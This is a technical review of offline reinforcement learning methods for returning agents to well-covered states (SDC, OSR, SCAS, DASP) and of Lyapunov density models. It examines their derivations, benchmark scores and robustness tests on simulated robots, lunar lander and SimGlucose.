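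Where the assumption fails, even the exact model can fall short. Suppose that a robot has stumbled, and that bracing returns it to its usual gait 80% of the time while carrying on does so 40% of the time. If the behaviour policy braces in 10% of such cases, the inverse model's probability for bracing, given a successful return, is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.4}\approx0.18$$

A policy trained on this target would brace 18% of the time, while a policy that solved the right-hand problem would always brace. The inverse model favours the action the behaviour policy usually took, even if another action leads back more reliably.

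### The shove tests

Jiang and colleagues tested recovery by disturbing the robot itself. They took policies trained on the medium-expert logs and interrupted each episode with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions, drawn from a Gaussian with a scale of 0.001. The scores are averages over four training runs. At 20 steps they were as follows, with the loss relative to an undisturbed episode in brackets:

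| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42.1 (32.5%) | 54.4 (51.0%) | 52.0 (47.3%) |
| SDC | 83.3 (17.8%) | 89.2 (20.9%) | 95.6 (9.2%) |
| OSR | 91.7 (3.2%) | 106.1 (6.2%) | 110.1 (3.7%) |
| OSR-v | 79.8 (19.5%) | 105.6 (6.7%) | 106.7 (5.5%) |

On HalfCheetah, OSR lost little more than the 2% of a 1,000-step episode that a 20-step disturbance takes up. CQL lost far more, so its robot was still running badly long after the disturbance ended. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, OSR lost less than SDC only after 20 steps. After 10 steps, SDC lost 1.5% on HalfCheetah and 1.9% on Hopper, while OSR lost 2.1% and 3.4%. On Walker2d, OSR lost less than SDC at all three disturbance lengths, though by under two percentage points after 5 and 10 steps.

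Actions range from −1 to 1, so adding noise of 0.001 to the policy's actions would hardly affect a robot's movement. The losses make more sense if the random actions replaced the policy's, which would leave the motors almost switched off for one second on HalfCheetah and 0.16 seconds on the other two robots. The test would then resemble a brief power failure more than a push. This is still worth testing, since Ayabe et al. (2024) point out that earlier work on the robustness of offline methods concentrated on disturbed states, although actuator failures matter as much.

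A more serious problem with the table is that its HalfCheetah and Walker2d scores for CQL, SDC and OSR-v match, to the decimal, the C-CQL paper's scores for CQL, SDC and C-CQL under the strongest observation noise. Two different experiments are very unlikely to produce the same six scores, so one of the papers probably describes its test wrongly. If the scores come from noisy observations, they measure tolerance of faulty readings, and OSR's scores may not be comparable with them. The Hopper scores differ between the papers, so they are safer evidence, and on Hopper both OSR and OSR-v did much better than SDC. The public code in the repository *OSR* includes a demonstration of OSR but not OSR-v, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

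OSR's small loss on HalfCheetah may also depend on the training data. When *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* repeated the test with medium logs, a version of OSR with ten Q-functions lost 24.3% there at 20 steps.

The supplement to the OSR paper adds a comparison with RORL, a method that trains the policy and Q-function to change little between nearby states. RORL scored 107.8 on undisturbed HalfCheetah, above OSR's 94.7, but fell to 55.6 after 20 random steps, so smoothness alone doesn't explain OSR's result. OSR also pulls the policy towards logged actions, and half the actions in these logs come from an expert. Jiang and colleagues didn't test how CQL combined with imitation on noisy states handles random steps, which would have been the most informative comparison.

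They also plotted the states that the policies visited after a shove, and found that OSR and SDC left the data much less than CQL did. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and distorts distances, so they show that there is a difference but don't reliably show how large it is.

### What each part of OSR contributes

The supplement does compare OSR with noisy imitation in undisturbed episodes. These are average scores over the three medium-expert logs:

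| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CQL | 90.7 |
| CQL with imitation of logged actions | 100.6 |
| CQL with imitation, noise added to states | 104.1 |
| OSR without noise | 104.7 |
| OSR | 107.4 |

Noisy imitation provides about four-fifths of OSR's gain over CQL, as expected from the cancellation. The remaining 3.3 points could come from the inverse model, but differences of this size can arise without any training in recovery. OSR without noise scored 4.1 points higher than plain imitation, although the cancellation implies that the two should match. Without CQL's pessimism, the inverse model averaged only about 60, so it can't replace protection against out-of-distribution actions.

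Across all 15 D4RL logs, OSR averaged 76.7 and SDC 70.2. OSR's lead comes entirely from two logs, Hopper medium-replay and Walker2d medium-replay. On the other 13, SDC averaged slightly higher. When Mao and colleagues later ran OSR on HalfCheetah medium-expert, it scored only 63.7, compared with 94.7 in the original paper.

OSR works only with very little noise. Raising the noise scale from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the Hopper score from 112.9 to 17.1 and the Walker2d score from 114.1 to 83.3. One possible cause is wrong labels, which get worse as the noise grows. Another is that the policy maximises the Q-function in perturbed states, where the Q-function is untrained. The second explanation fits better with the results of the ten-Q-function version. That version trained on medium logs with noise of 0.05 on HalfCheetah and 0.07 on Walker2d, and lost only a few points in undisturbed episodes.

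Jiang and colleagues also started episodes in artificial states, generated by a network trained to produce states that resemble logged ones but confuse the behaviour policy. OSR recovered from 70% of them on HalfCheetah, 89% on Hopper and 32% on Walker2d, compared with 34%, 39% and 13% for CQL. This is better evidence of recovery than the shove tests, because the states don't come from the kind of noise OSR trained on. But they probably lie fairly close to the data, because the network was trained to make them realistic.

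After 100 random steps, the Walker2d robot fell and OSR could not recover it. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the log lacks information about states that far away, and they expect OSR and SDC to work only within about the noise scale $\beta$ of the data. For OSR on HalfCheetah, $\beta$ is 0.003, while the simulator's random starting states alone vary by up to 0.1 in each dimension.

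## SCAS and DASP: returning to the better or denser parts of the data

SDC and OSR train a policy to return to wherever the behaviour policy would have gone next, even if that was a poor state. Both also need conservative Q-learning (CQL) to suppress out-of-distribution (OOD) actions. SCAS, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a single term to correct state deviations and suppress OOD actions, and gives more weight to transitions to higher-value states. DASP, published in 2026, steers the policy towards states where the logged data are dense.

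### Weighting the return by value

SCAS starts from $U(s'|s)$, the distribution of next states in the log, which SDC models with a variational autoencoder (VAE). It looks for a new distribution $U^*$ that favours valuable next states without moving far from $U$, by maximising in each logged state

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim U^*(\cdot|s)}[V(s')] - D_{KL}\big(U^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,U(\cdot|s)\big)$$

The solution is

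$$U^*(s'|s) = \frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}}{Z(s)}\,U(s'|s)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two next states are equally common and have values of 10 and 11, the better one gets 73% of the probability at $\alpha=1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=5$, the setting that Mao and colleagues use. A next state that never follows $s$ in the log keeps a probability of zero.

The policy should then reach these next states from $\hat s$, a copy of $s$ with noise added. SCAS therefore minimises the divergence $D_{KL}(U^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot|\hat s,\pi(\hat s)))$, where $\hat P$ is the dynamics model. Dropping the part that doesn't depend on the policy leaves this quantity to maximise:

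$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim D}\left[\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}}{Z(s)}\,\log\hat P(s'|\hat s,\pi(\hat s))\right]$$

The average runs over logged pairs of states, so SCAS doesn't need SDC's separate model of $U$.

Because $Z(s)$ is hard to estimate, Mao and colleagues replace it with $e^{\alpha V(s)}$. They also use a dynamics model $f$ that predicts a single next state, which turns the log-probability into a squared error:

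$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim D,\;\hat s}\left[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\big\|f(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\|^2\right]$$

The policy maximises $(1-\lambda)\,Q-\lambda L$, with $\lambda=0.25$ and $Q$ rescaled to a standard size. The paper prints a plus sign before the squared error, which would push the policy away from the data, but the derivation requires a minus sign.

When states are continuous, values influence the result only because $Z(s)$ is replaced. Each state practically occurs once in the log, with one next state, so a $Z(s)$ computed directly from the log would equal $e^{\alpha V(s')}$ and every weight would be 1. Mao and colleagues nevertheless argue that the replacement matters little because it affects only the relative weights of different logged states.

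The new weight depends on how much value a transition gains, which is different from the value of its destination. In the plane example, suppose the logged journeys run parallel to the line at different heights, and the lower ones end in a much better place. Each journey stays at its own height, so $V(s')-V(s)$ can be the same for all of them. SCAS then weights their transitions equally and pulls a displaced agent back no more strongly than a version without values would. SCAS steers towards better states only if the log contains transitions that lead to them.

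The weight also leaves out the immediate reward. Suppose one action earns a reward of 10 and leads to a state with value 50, while another earns nothing and leads to a state with value 52. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first action is worth 59.5 and the second 51.5, yet the second gets a weight about 22,000 times as large. Mao and colleagues cap the weights at 50, which narrows this gap, and the $Q$ term includes the reward, but the two parts of the objective can still favor different actions.

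Squared error also favours landing in the empty space between two clusters of logged next states, a problem that SDC's distance measure avoids.

### How the same term suppresses unfamiliar actions

SCAS has no CQL term. Mao and colleagues prove that its own term can keep actions within the support of the behaviour policy $\pi_D$. Proposition 1 assumes a deterministic environment and no noise, so that $\hat s=s$. The log-probability version of the term is then largest for the policy

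$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{\alpha V(s'_a)}}{Z(s)}\,\pi_D(a|s)$$

where $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Following this policy reproduces $U^*$ exactly, so the divergence is zero and no policy can do better. An action that the behaviour policy never takes has $\pi_D(a|s)=0$, so $\pi^*$ never takes it either.

Proposition 2 extends the result to environments with random transitions. If a policy gives some probability to actions not logged in state $s$, splitting that probability equally among the logged actions makes at least one logged next state more likely and none less likely. The best policy therefore uses only logged actions.

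Both proofs apply to the tabular setting, where states and actions are finite and the dynamics model is a table of frequencies from the log. An action missing from the log has no recorded outcome in that table, so it can't lead to a logged next state. A neural network predicts an outcome for every action, and it may predict that an unlogged action leads to a logged state. SCAS doesn't penalise that action, even though its Q-value is an extrapolation. Mao and colleagues describe their constraint as looser and applying to next states instead of actions.

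A policy that stays within the data's support can still change how often it visits each state. At the fork where the behaviour policy goes left 5% of the time, SCAS lets a policy always go left if that side is more valuable, because the log contains left turns. OptiDICE penalises the same change. Mao and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage of SCAS, because methods that match the data more strictly depend more on its average quality.

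The propositions cover the term alone, whereas the practical objective gives three-quarters of its weight to $Q$. To test whether the term still works in that objective, Mao and colleagues trained SCAS, SCAS with $\lambda=0$, and both SDC and OSR without CQL. They compared each method's learned Q-values with the real return of the SCAS policy, measured over 1,000 episodes. Q-values far above any achievable return are the usual symptom of OOD actions.

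Only the SCAS estimates stayed close to the real return, while the other three diverged early in training. This agrees with the OSR supplement, where the inverse model did poorly without CQL. SDC likely failed in part because its distance measure levels off when the predicted next state is far from its target, whereas squared error keeps growing. SDC's correction therefore does little to counter a strong pull from the Q-function. The comparison doesn't rule out that SDC could work without CQL at a different correction strength.

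SCAS still did well on most tasks with $\lambda=1$, which removes $Q$ from the policy's objective. Much of its performance therefore comes from imitating the outcomes of logged transitions that led to higher-value states.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

Mao and colleagues used the same settings for SCAS on every dataset. For SDC, they tuned CQL's settings separately for each dataset, and for OSR, they followed the OSR paper's tuning. The scores below are totals over 12 runner datasets and six AntMaze datasets.

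| Method | Runners | AntMaze | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAS | 810.1 | 410.8 | 140 |
| IQL | 718.8 | 392.4 | 100 |
| SDC | 714.6 | 289.2 | 420 |
| CQL | 708.9 | 218.0 | 250 |
| OSR | 606.7 | 185.2 | 300 |

SCAS beats IQL by 91 points in total on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and about 85 of those points come from Hopper. On Hopper medium, SCAS scored 102.5 and IQL 66.2. The two methods were almost level on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On AntMaze, SCAS leads IQL by an average of only three points per dataset, and the score on one of the six datasets varied by about 17 points between runs. Its AntMaze lead over SDC and OSR is large.

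Results on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower logs from more cautious policies, are better evidence for the fixed settings. SCAS totalled 548.7 over nine datasets, while the model-based method MOBILE totalled 546.5 with settings tuned for each dataset. SCAS again did best on Hopper, and MOBILE did better on all three HalfCheetah datasets.

Mao and colleagues also added the SCAS term to three other methods. Over nine runner datasets, it raised the total score of CQL from 678.4 to 755.5, IQL from 692.4 to 730.3 and TD3+BC from 677.4 to 693.2. None of the combinations beat SCAS alone, which scored 764.9. TD3+BC improved only on the three Hopper datasets and got worse on the other six. Mao and colleagues suggest that two forms of action suppression together make a policy too cautious.

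The most direct test of value weighting in SCAS was to vary $\alpha$, where $\alpha=0$ gives plain state correction. On four AntMaze datasets, good scores required a large $\alpha$, but performance fell again at $\alpha=10$, probably because a few transitions then dominate the training.

RORL, the smoothness method from the OSR comparison, scored higher than SCAS on the runners. It uses an ensemble of Q-functions and totalled 870.8 on the nine datasets. SCAS totalled 806.6, even after Mao and colleagues chose the better of two values of $\lambda$ for each dataset, and RORL was ahead on all nine. On AntMaze, tuned SCAS led by 440.6 to 390.3. RORL has no mechanism for returning to the data, so a high score on the undisturbed runners doesn't require one.

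### A maze with a region missing

A better test of state correction starts the agent outside the area the data covers. Mao and colleagues did this in an open rectangular map, 3 units wide and 5 long, where a point agent must reach a goal at (2, 3). They deleted every transition that touched the rectangle between (0, 0) and (1.5, 2.5), a quarter of the map, and started each test episode at a random position in that rectangle.

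SCAS took an average of 22.8 steps to leave the missing region, compared with 37.7 for IQL. It scored 571.9 on D4RL, compared with 335.0 for IQL, and its score varied by about 3 points between runs, while IQL's varied by about 115. The displacement was much larger than the noise used in training, which had a scale of 0.003.

That difference in scale makes it hard to attribute the result to the correction term. Training never placed the agent more than a tiny distance from a logged state, so across most of the missing region the policy relied on its network's extrapolation. The goal also lies only 0.7 units beyond the region's far corner, so from most starting points the direction to the goal is nearly the same as the direction back to the data. A policy that had learned to approach the goal from every side would do well at both. Placing the goal on the opposite side of the map from the nearest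 data would distinguish the two behaviors.

Mao and colleagues also disturbed the running robots by adding random noise of magnitude 0.5 to their actions, which range from −1 to 1, for varying numbers of steps. SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance and lost less of its score. They left OSR out of this test.

### Scores that changed when rivals ran the methods again

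Several of the SDC and OSR scores in the SCAS paper differ greatly from those their developers published. Each cell below gives the developers' score first, then the SCAS paper's score. For CQL, the first score is from the SDC paper.

| Dataset | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 48.6 → 88.7 | 48.2 → 94.8 | 96.7 → 42.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 26.7 → 81.8 | 30.3 → 78.5 | 87.9 → 78.1 |
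| Hopper medium | 58.0 → 53.0 | 91.3 → 64.7 | 83.1 → 62.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 62.4 → 75.6 | 101.3 → 76.3 | 94.7 → 63.7 |

On Hopper medium-replay, OSR originally scored twice as high as SDC, but the SCAS paper reports SDC scoring more than twice as high as OSR.

The dataset version probably explains most of the change in SDC's scores on the medium-replay logs. Mao and colleagues used the second version of D4RL, while the CQL scores that Zhang and colleagues list match those published for the first version. SDC gets its Q-function from CQL, and the two methods' scores moved together on these logs and on HalfCheetah random, where CQL fell from 35.4 to 17.5 and SDC from 36.2 to 14.2.

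The version doesn't explain the other two rows, where SDC lost most of its advantage over CQL. Its lead on HalfCheetah medium-expert shrank from 39 points to less than one. Over all 12 runner datasets, SDC's new total is 714.6 and CQL's is 708.9, a difference of about half a point per dataset. Mao and colleagues reimplemented SDC, so they may have introduced an error, but carelessness is less likely because Xiangyang Ji is an author of both papers.

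The fall in OSR's scores is harder to explain. Mao and colleagues ran the official code and tuned it for each dataset as the OSR paper specifies. The original 96.7 is close to what CQL scores on the second version of the data, so a change of version is unlikely to have halved OSR's score. But Jiang and colleagues found OSR very sensitive to its noise scale, so a small difference between the settings in the code and those used for the published results could change the scores a lot.

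Whether SCAS outperforms OSR depends on which scores are right. OSR's published average of 69.2 over 12 runner datasets gives a total of about 830, higher than SCAS's 810.1. Nobody has settled this by running all three methods from their developers' own code, on the same data and with the same tuning effort.

### DASP: steering towards dense states

DASP (Density-Aware Safety Perception) comes from *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by two of OSR's developers, Ke Jiang and Xiaoyang Tan, with Wen Jiang. It doesn't give the policy a particular next state to reach. From a perturbed state $\hat s$, the policy instead maximises the expected log-density of the next state:

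$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s),\;\hat s'\sim P(\cdot|\hat s,a)}\left[\log d_D(\hat s')\right]$$

In the plane example with logged journeys spread around the line, SDC moves an agent at height 0.3 back by only 0.003 per step when the noise scale is 0.01. Under DASP's objective, the best next height is 0 whatever the noise scale, because the density peaks there. If the data are equally dense all along the line, the density term does not depend on the agent's forward speed, so the Q-function determines the speed. SDC and SCAS both pull the speed towards the logged one.

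If DASP always favored denser states, it would push the policy toward the most common one, such as a starting position where the robot waited during logging. DASP therefore clips the density score at a threshold, above which denser states score no higher.

Computing the objective requires a dynamics model and a density model, and DASP trains both together as a VAE. An encoder $q_1(z|s')$ turns a next state into a short code $z$, a decoder $p(s'|z)$ turns the code back into a state, and a second encoder $q_2(z|s,a)$ predicts the code from the state and action that came before. With $p(z)$ as a standard Gaussian, Theorem 1 states that the expected log-density is at least

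$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_1}\log p(s'|z) - D_{KL}\big(q_1(z|s')\,\|\,q_2(z|s,a)\big)\Big] - D_{KL}\big(q_2(z|s,a)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

An ordinary VAE has the same lower bound but with a single penalty, $D_{KL}(q_1(z|s')\,\|\,p(z))$. If $q_2$ is exactly the average of $q_1$ over the possible next states, that penalty splits into the two shown here. The split is useful because $q_2$ doesn't take the next state as input, so $q_2$ and the decoder together form a dynamics model.

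The bound requires $q_2$ to be that average. Training pushes the encoders towards it on logged transitions, but nothing enforces it for the perturbed states and new actions that DASP has to score. For these inputs, the model predicts the next state and then scores its own prediction. The first term of the formula compares the decoder's output with more output from the same decoder, so it measures how much the predictions vary and gives little information about whether the state is common in the log. Most of the information about density therefore has to come from the codes.

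The printed formulas also have a sign problem. The policy maximises a score that is a clipped version of the training loss, but this loss is low for familiar states, so maximising it would favour unfamiliar ones. The paper's reported scores are consistent only with the negative of the loss, so the code presumably reverses the sign.

### DASP's objections to earlier methods

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that SDC matches the behaviour policy's next states too strictly, which can rule out better routes that the data cover equally well. The plane example supports this, since an agent has no reason to copy the logged speed if the data are dense all along the line.

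The DASP paper's other objection is that OSR and SCAS depend on separately trained dynamics models, which are hard to learn from logged data and whose errors compound. This is less convincing, because OSR uses an inverse model, SCAS predicts only one step ahead, and DASP itself depends on a forward model trained on the same log. An earlier version of the paper argues more narrowly that SCAS is at a disadvantage when the environment is random. This is true of the practical version of SCAS, because a model trained with squared error predicts the average outcome even if that outcome never occurs.

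The paper also presents density guidance as new to OOD state correction in offline reinforcement learning, but *CDSA* (2024) had already used it. CDSA estimates the direction in which the data density rises fastest from the current state, uses an inverse dynamics model to find an action that moves the agent that way, and adds this to the policy's own action. CDSA reports that this is more stable than following the density of a predicted next state, because it relies on only one predictive network. DASP is closer to the predicted-state approach.

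Other recent work still concentrates on unfamiliar actions. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes the main value-based methods by how each avoids overestimating the value of OOD actions.

### What DASP adds to an ensemble

The DASP paper compares average scores over 15 runner datasets and six AntMaze datasets:

| Method | Runners | AntMaze |
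|---|---|---|
| DASP | 89.0 | 68.6 |
| OSR-10 (OSR with ten Q-functions) | 86.2 | 64.3 |
| RORL | 85.7 | 65.1 |
| SCAS | 76.3 | 68.5 |
| SDC | 70.2 | 48.2 |

DASP beat RORL on 14 of the 15 runner datasets, usually by a few points. The SDC row combines the AntMaze scores that Mao and colleagues obtained with the original runner scores, including 48.2 on Hopper medium-replay. DASP scored 104.1 on that dataset, 56 points above SDC's original score and 9 above the newer one.

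The comparison with SCAS gives little evidence about density as a target, because DASP uses a stronger Q-function. DASP builds on RORL's code and uses ten Q-functions, while SCAS uses four. The larger ensemble probably explains most of the gap. OSR's published average rose from 76.7 to 86.2 with ten Q-functions, whereas DASP's correction adds only 3.3 points to RORL.

Tests of the correction's weight support the same conclusion. At the lowest weight, 0.01, DASP scored 66.0, 104.8 and 101.6 on the medium logs for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, nearly the same as RORL's 66.8, 104.8 and 102.4. With the best weight for each robot, DASP scored 70.4, 108.6 and 108.6. At a weight of 100, its scores fell to 51.6, 100.8 and 85.6. The developers chose the weights by comparing returns in the simulator, so the gain of four to six points over RORL is probably a little overstated.

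DASP's score also separated good actions from bad ones in a test on logged HalfCheetah states. Actions from a well-trained policy scored 0.64 on average, and random actions scored 0.38. Using the simulator's true next states instead of DASP's predictions gave 0.61 and 0.37, so the predictions were good enough for this purpose. But well-trained and random actions are easy to tell apart, and the test started from logged states, where the model is most accurate.

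For recovery itself, the developers repeated OSR's shove test with policies trained on medium logs. These are the scores after the strongest disturbance, with the loss relative to an undisturbed episode in brackets:

| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.4 (47.0%) | 34.0 (27.8%) | 50.8 (24.3%) | 54.6 (20.5%) |
| Hopper | 82.1 (21.7%) | 75.5 (17.3%) | 94.7 (10.2%) | 89.5 (15.8%) |
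| Walker2d | 71.8 (29.9%) | 65.3 (19.5%) | 88.6 (13.1%) | 89.1 (14.4%) |

All three correction methods lost less of their score than RORL did, which is the clearest evidence here that correction helps. But DASP's density target didn't prove better than OSR's target. Across three robots and three disturbance strengths, DASP lost a larger share of its score than OSR-10 did in seven of the nine cases.

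DASP also used different settings for the disturbed robots, with training noise of 0.05 instead of 0.001 on HalfCheetah and 0.07 instead of 0.01 on Walker2d. The policies that recovered from the shoves are therefore not the ones behind DASP's main results. The reported losses imply that they score lower without disturbance, at about 69 instead of 70.4 on HalfCheetah and 104 instead of 108.6 on Walker2d.

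## Lyapunov density models: guaranteeing that the system can stay in the data

SDC, OSR, SCAS and DASP all judge an action by the next state it leads to, which can be too little lookahead. For example, a log may cover every step of a corridor but contain almost no data from the room at its end. An agent that can't turn round in the corridor will end up in that room. A Lyapunov density model (LDM) scores an action by the lowest data density that the system will have to pass through afterwards, however far ahead. Kang and colleagues use this score after deployment to reject actions before the system takes them.

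### Control Lyapunov functions and control-invariant sets

The method borrows from control theory, which has long studied how to keep a system within limits forever. An equilibrium point is a state that some action can hold, such as a drone hovering in place. A control Lyapunov function $W$ assigns every state an energy, which is zero at the equilibrium point and positive everywhere else. In every state, at least one action must exist that doesn't raise the energy:

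$$W(s)\ge W(f(s,a))\quad\text{for some action } a$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state. The states at or below any given energy therefore form a control-invariant set, meaning that if the system starts in the set, a controller can keep it there forever.

Control invariance is a stricter requirement than being within the limits now. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The set of states from which the car can still stop in time is control-invariant, but the set of all states in which it isn't touching the wall is not.

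### From energy to data density

Kang and colleagues replace the equilibrium point with the data distribution $P(s,a)$. They assume a deterministic environment and define an LDM as a continuous function $G(s,a)$ that meets two conditions for every state-action pair:

- Some next action $a'$ satisfies $G(s,a)\ge G(f(s,a),a')$, so the agent can always keep $G$ from rising.
- $G(s,a)\ge -\log P(s,a)$, so $G$ is high wherever the data is thin.

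Suppose the agent starts from a state-action pair with $G(s,a)\le-\log c$, where $c$ is a chosen density threshold. It can choose each later action so that $G$ does not rise, which keeps $G$ at or below $-\log c$. Because $G$ is never below $-\log P$, the agent can stay at density $c$ or higher forever, which is the main theorem.

Some functions meet both conditions but are useless. If $G$ is the same huge number everywhere, it never rises, but no action passes the test. Kang and colleagues therefore look for the maximal LDM, which allows as many actions as the guarantee permits:

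$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t\ge0}\ -\log P(s_t,a_t)$$

The maximum is reached at the least dense pair on a path, and the minimum is reached at the path whose least dense pair has the highest density. $G$ is therefore the negative logarithm of the lowest density on that path.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, so the limit on $G$ is $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, and the agent has two actions to choose from:

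| | Density now | Density afterwards | $-\log$ of density now | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 at the next step | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Action 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 forever | 1.20 | 1.20 |

A check on the current density allows both actions and favours action 1, but the LDM allows only action 2, because every path that starts with action 1 passes through a density of 0.1.

### Why planning further ahead doesn't replace it

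A planner could instead check the density of every step in its plan. Kang and colleagues construct a case in which this check fails at any planning horizon, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data.

A planner that looks only 10 steps ahead can lead an agent out of the data. Suppose the agent starts at cell 0 of a long row, gaining 1 for each step right and losing 1 for each step left. Some logged journeys go left to cell −10 and stay there, while others go right to cell 10, where the agent takes one of a hundred different actions. Each logged step has a density of 1/22, except at cell 10, where each action has a density a hundred times lower. The planner finds ten steps to the right with acceptable density and takes the first. From there the log contains only steps to the right, so the agent must eventually leave the dense region. An LDM sends the agent left, where the density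 stays at 1/22 forever.

The example also shows a weakness in using the joint density of states and actions. Cell 10 appears in the log as often as cell 9, but its data is spread over more actions, so each state-action pair has a lower density. An LDM can therefore steer a system away from a state because the behaviour policy tried many actions there, even though varied actions are often what a learner needs most.

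### Learning the model from a log

With $E(s,a)=-\log P(s,a)$ from a density model, an algorithm can compute $G$ by repeating one update:

$$\mathcal{T}G(s,a)=\max\Big\{E(s,a),\ \gamma\min_{a'}G(f(s,a),a')\Big\}$$

The update resembles the Bellman equation, but it keeps the larger of two numbers instead of adding a reward, so a single bad step far ahead isn't averaged away. If $\gamma=1$ and $G$ starts equal to $E$, each round takes one more future step into account. The value of action 1 rises from 0.69 to 2.30 after one round. Kang and colleagues prove that the values converge to the maximal LDM wherever it is finite.

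In practice, Kang and colleagues fit a normalising flow to the log, then train one network for $G$ and another for a policy that minimises it. The log supplies the next states, so this training needs no dynamics model. Because the minimum over $a'$ includes actions that are not in the log, they also add the CQL penalty with its sign reversed.

How many high-density states remain in the control-invariant set depends on what the log contains. Kang and colleagues computed the exact LDM for a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards without control. When the logged actions were random and centred on zero, the control-invariant set at a high density was tiny, because staying near the centre required actions that the log rarely contained. When a noisy stabilising controller produced the log, the set included most of the dense region. An LDM can therefore certify a way to stay in the data only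 if the log already contains each of its steps.

### Constraining a planner

Kang and colleagues use the LDM as a constraint in model-predictive control. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts their outcomes with a learned dynamics model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. Every step of a plan must satisfy $G(s_t,a_t)\le-\log c$. If no sampled sequence meets this constraint, the system takes the action given by the policy that minimises $G$.

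The planner in the experiments looked only one step ahead, sampling 1,024 actions for two of the tasks and 8,000 for the other. With a one-step horizon, the constraint depends only on the current state and the candidate action, so errors in the dynamics model can affect the planner's estimate of reward but not which actions the constraint allows.

### Recoverability and the error bound

A learned LDM is only approximately right. Let $\epsilon_{ls}$ be the largest average error the network makes when fitting one update, $\hat G_K$ the learned function after $K$ updates, and $\hat G^*$ the function that exact updates would reach. Kang and colleagues state that

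$$\|\hat G_K-\hat G^*\|_P\le\frac{R\,\epsilon_{ls}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^K\|E-\hat G^*\|_\infty$$

The left side is the average error over the data distribution. The last term uses the largest difference anywhere and vanishes as training goes on. $R$ is the recoverability constant:

$$R=\sup\frac{P(s_T,a_T)}{P(s_0,a_0)}$$

where the supremum runs over all starting pairs with positive density and everything the agent could do afterwards. It measures how much denser a region the system can reach than the one it starts in. If $R$ is small, a system that has reached a thin region can't get back to a dense one.

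The ratio appears to be inverted in the bound. A fitting error on a rare pair barely affects the average, but it carries over to every common pair that leads there. The bound should therefore depend on how far the density can fall along a path, and a step of the printed proof needs that ratio. Suppose that pair A makes up 90% of the log and always leads to pair B, which makes up 10% and repeats forever. The density never rises, so $R=1$, and with $\gamma=0.5$ the bound after long training is $2\epsilon_{ls}$. However, an error confined to B can produce an average error of $5.5\,\epsilon_{ls}$. Inverting the ratio gives $R=9$ and a bound of $18\,\epsilon_{ls}$, which holds.

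For a planner, the fitting error matters through the density it can still guarantee. If the flow's log-density is never off by more than $\epsilon_p$, and the agent takes an action with $\hat G\le-\log c$, then for every later step $t$ some sequence of actions gives

$$\log P(s_t,a_t)\ge\gamma^{-t}\left(\log c-\frac{R\,\epsilon_{ls}\,e^{\epsilon_p}}{c\,(1-\gamma)}\right)-\epsilon_p$$

The fraction is large in practice. With $c=0.2$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=1$, an average fitting error of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed density from 0.2 to about 0.001, even if the flow is perfect.

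### Why a discount weakens the guarantee

The factor $\gamma^{-t}$ appears because a discounted LDM multiplies the density score at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which understates how thin the data is at later steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of 0.2 and no errors, the guaranteed density falls from 0.2 at the start to about 0.012 after 100 steps and practically zero after 300.

A stronger discount can change which actions pass. In the example with two actions, suppose action 1 leads to the density of 0.1 after four steps instead of one. With $\gamma=0.9$, its score is $0.9^4\times2.30$, or 1.51, which is below the limit of 1.61, so the action passes.

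Replanning at every step helps because the planner can detect the danger as it gets closer, but by then it may be unavoidable. Setting $\gamma=1$ removes the problem, but the error bound then requires the system to reach, within a fixed number of steps, states where $G$ and the density score are nearly equal. Kang and colleagues expect stable systems to do this.

### Hopper, lunar lander and SimGlucose

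Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks:

| Task | Size of state and action | Log | Aim in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 and 3 | 8.5 million transitions from noisy experts heading for random places | Hop to a given position |
| Lunar lander | 8 and 2 | 1.65 million transitions from a noisy expert landing in random places | Land on a given pad |
| SimGlucose, a simulated patient | 2 and 1 | 1 million transitions from a standard insulin controller | Keep blood glucose near a target |

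Kang and colleagues compared four planners, all with learned dynamics models. One had no constraint, and the others limited the LDM, the density, or the disagreement among five dynamics models. They used five random seeds per task and gave each limit its best threshold. The planner without a constraint rarely succeeded, the density and ensemble limits helped, and the LDM limit did best on all three tasks. They used $\gamma=1$ for the hopper and the lander, and 0.9 for SimGlucose.

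The experiments put the density limit at a disadvantage by using a one-step horizon, the shortest possible. Kang and colleagues note that planners with a density limit commonly look 10 or 20 steps ahead. Their constructed example proves that such a planner can still fail, but the experiments don't show how often it would fail on these tasks.

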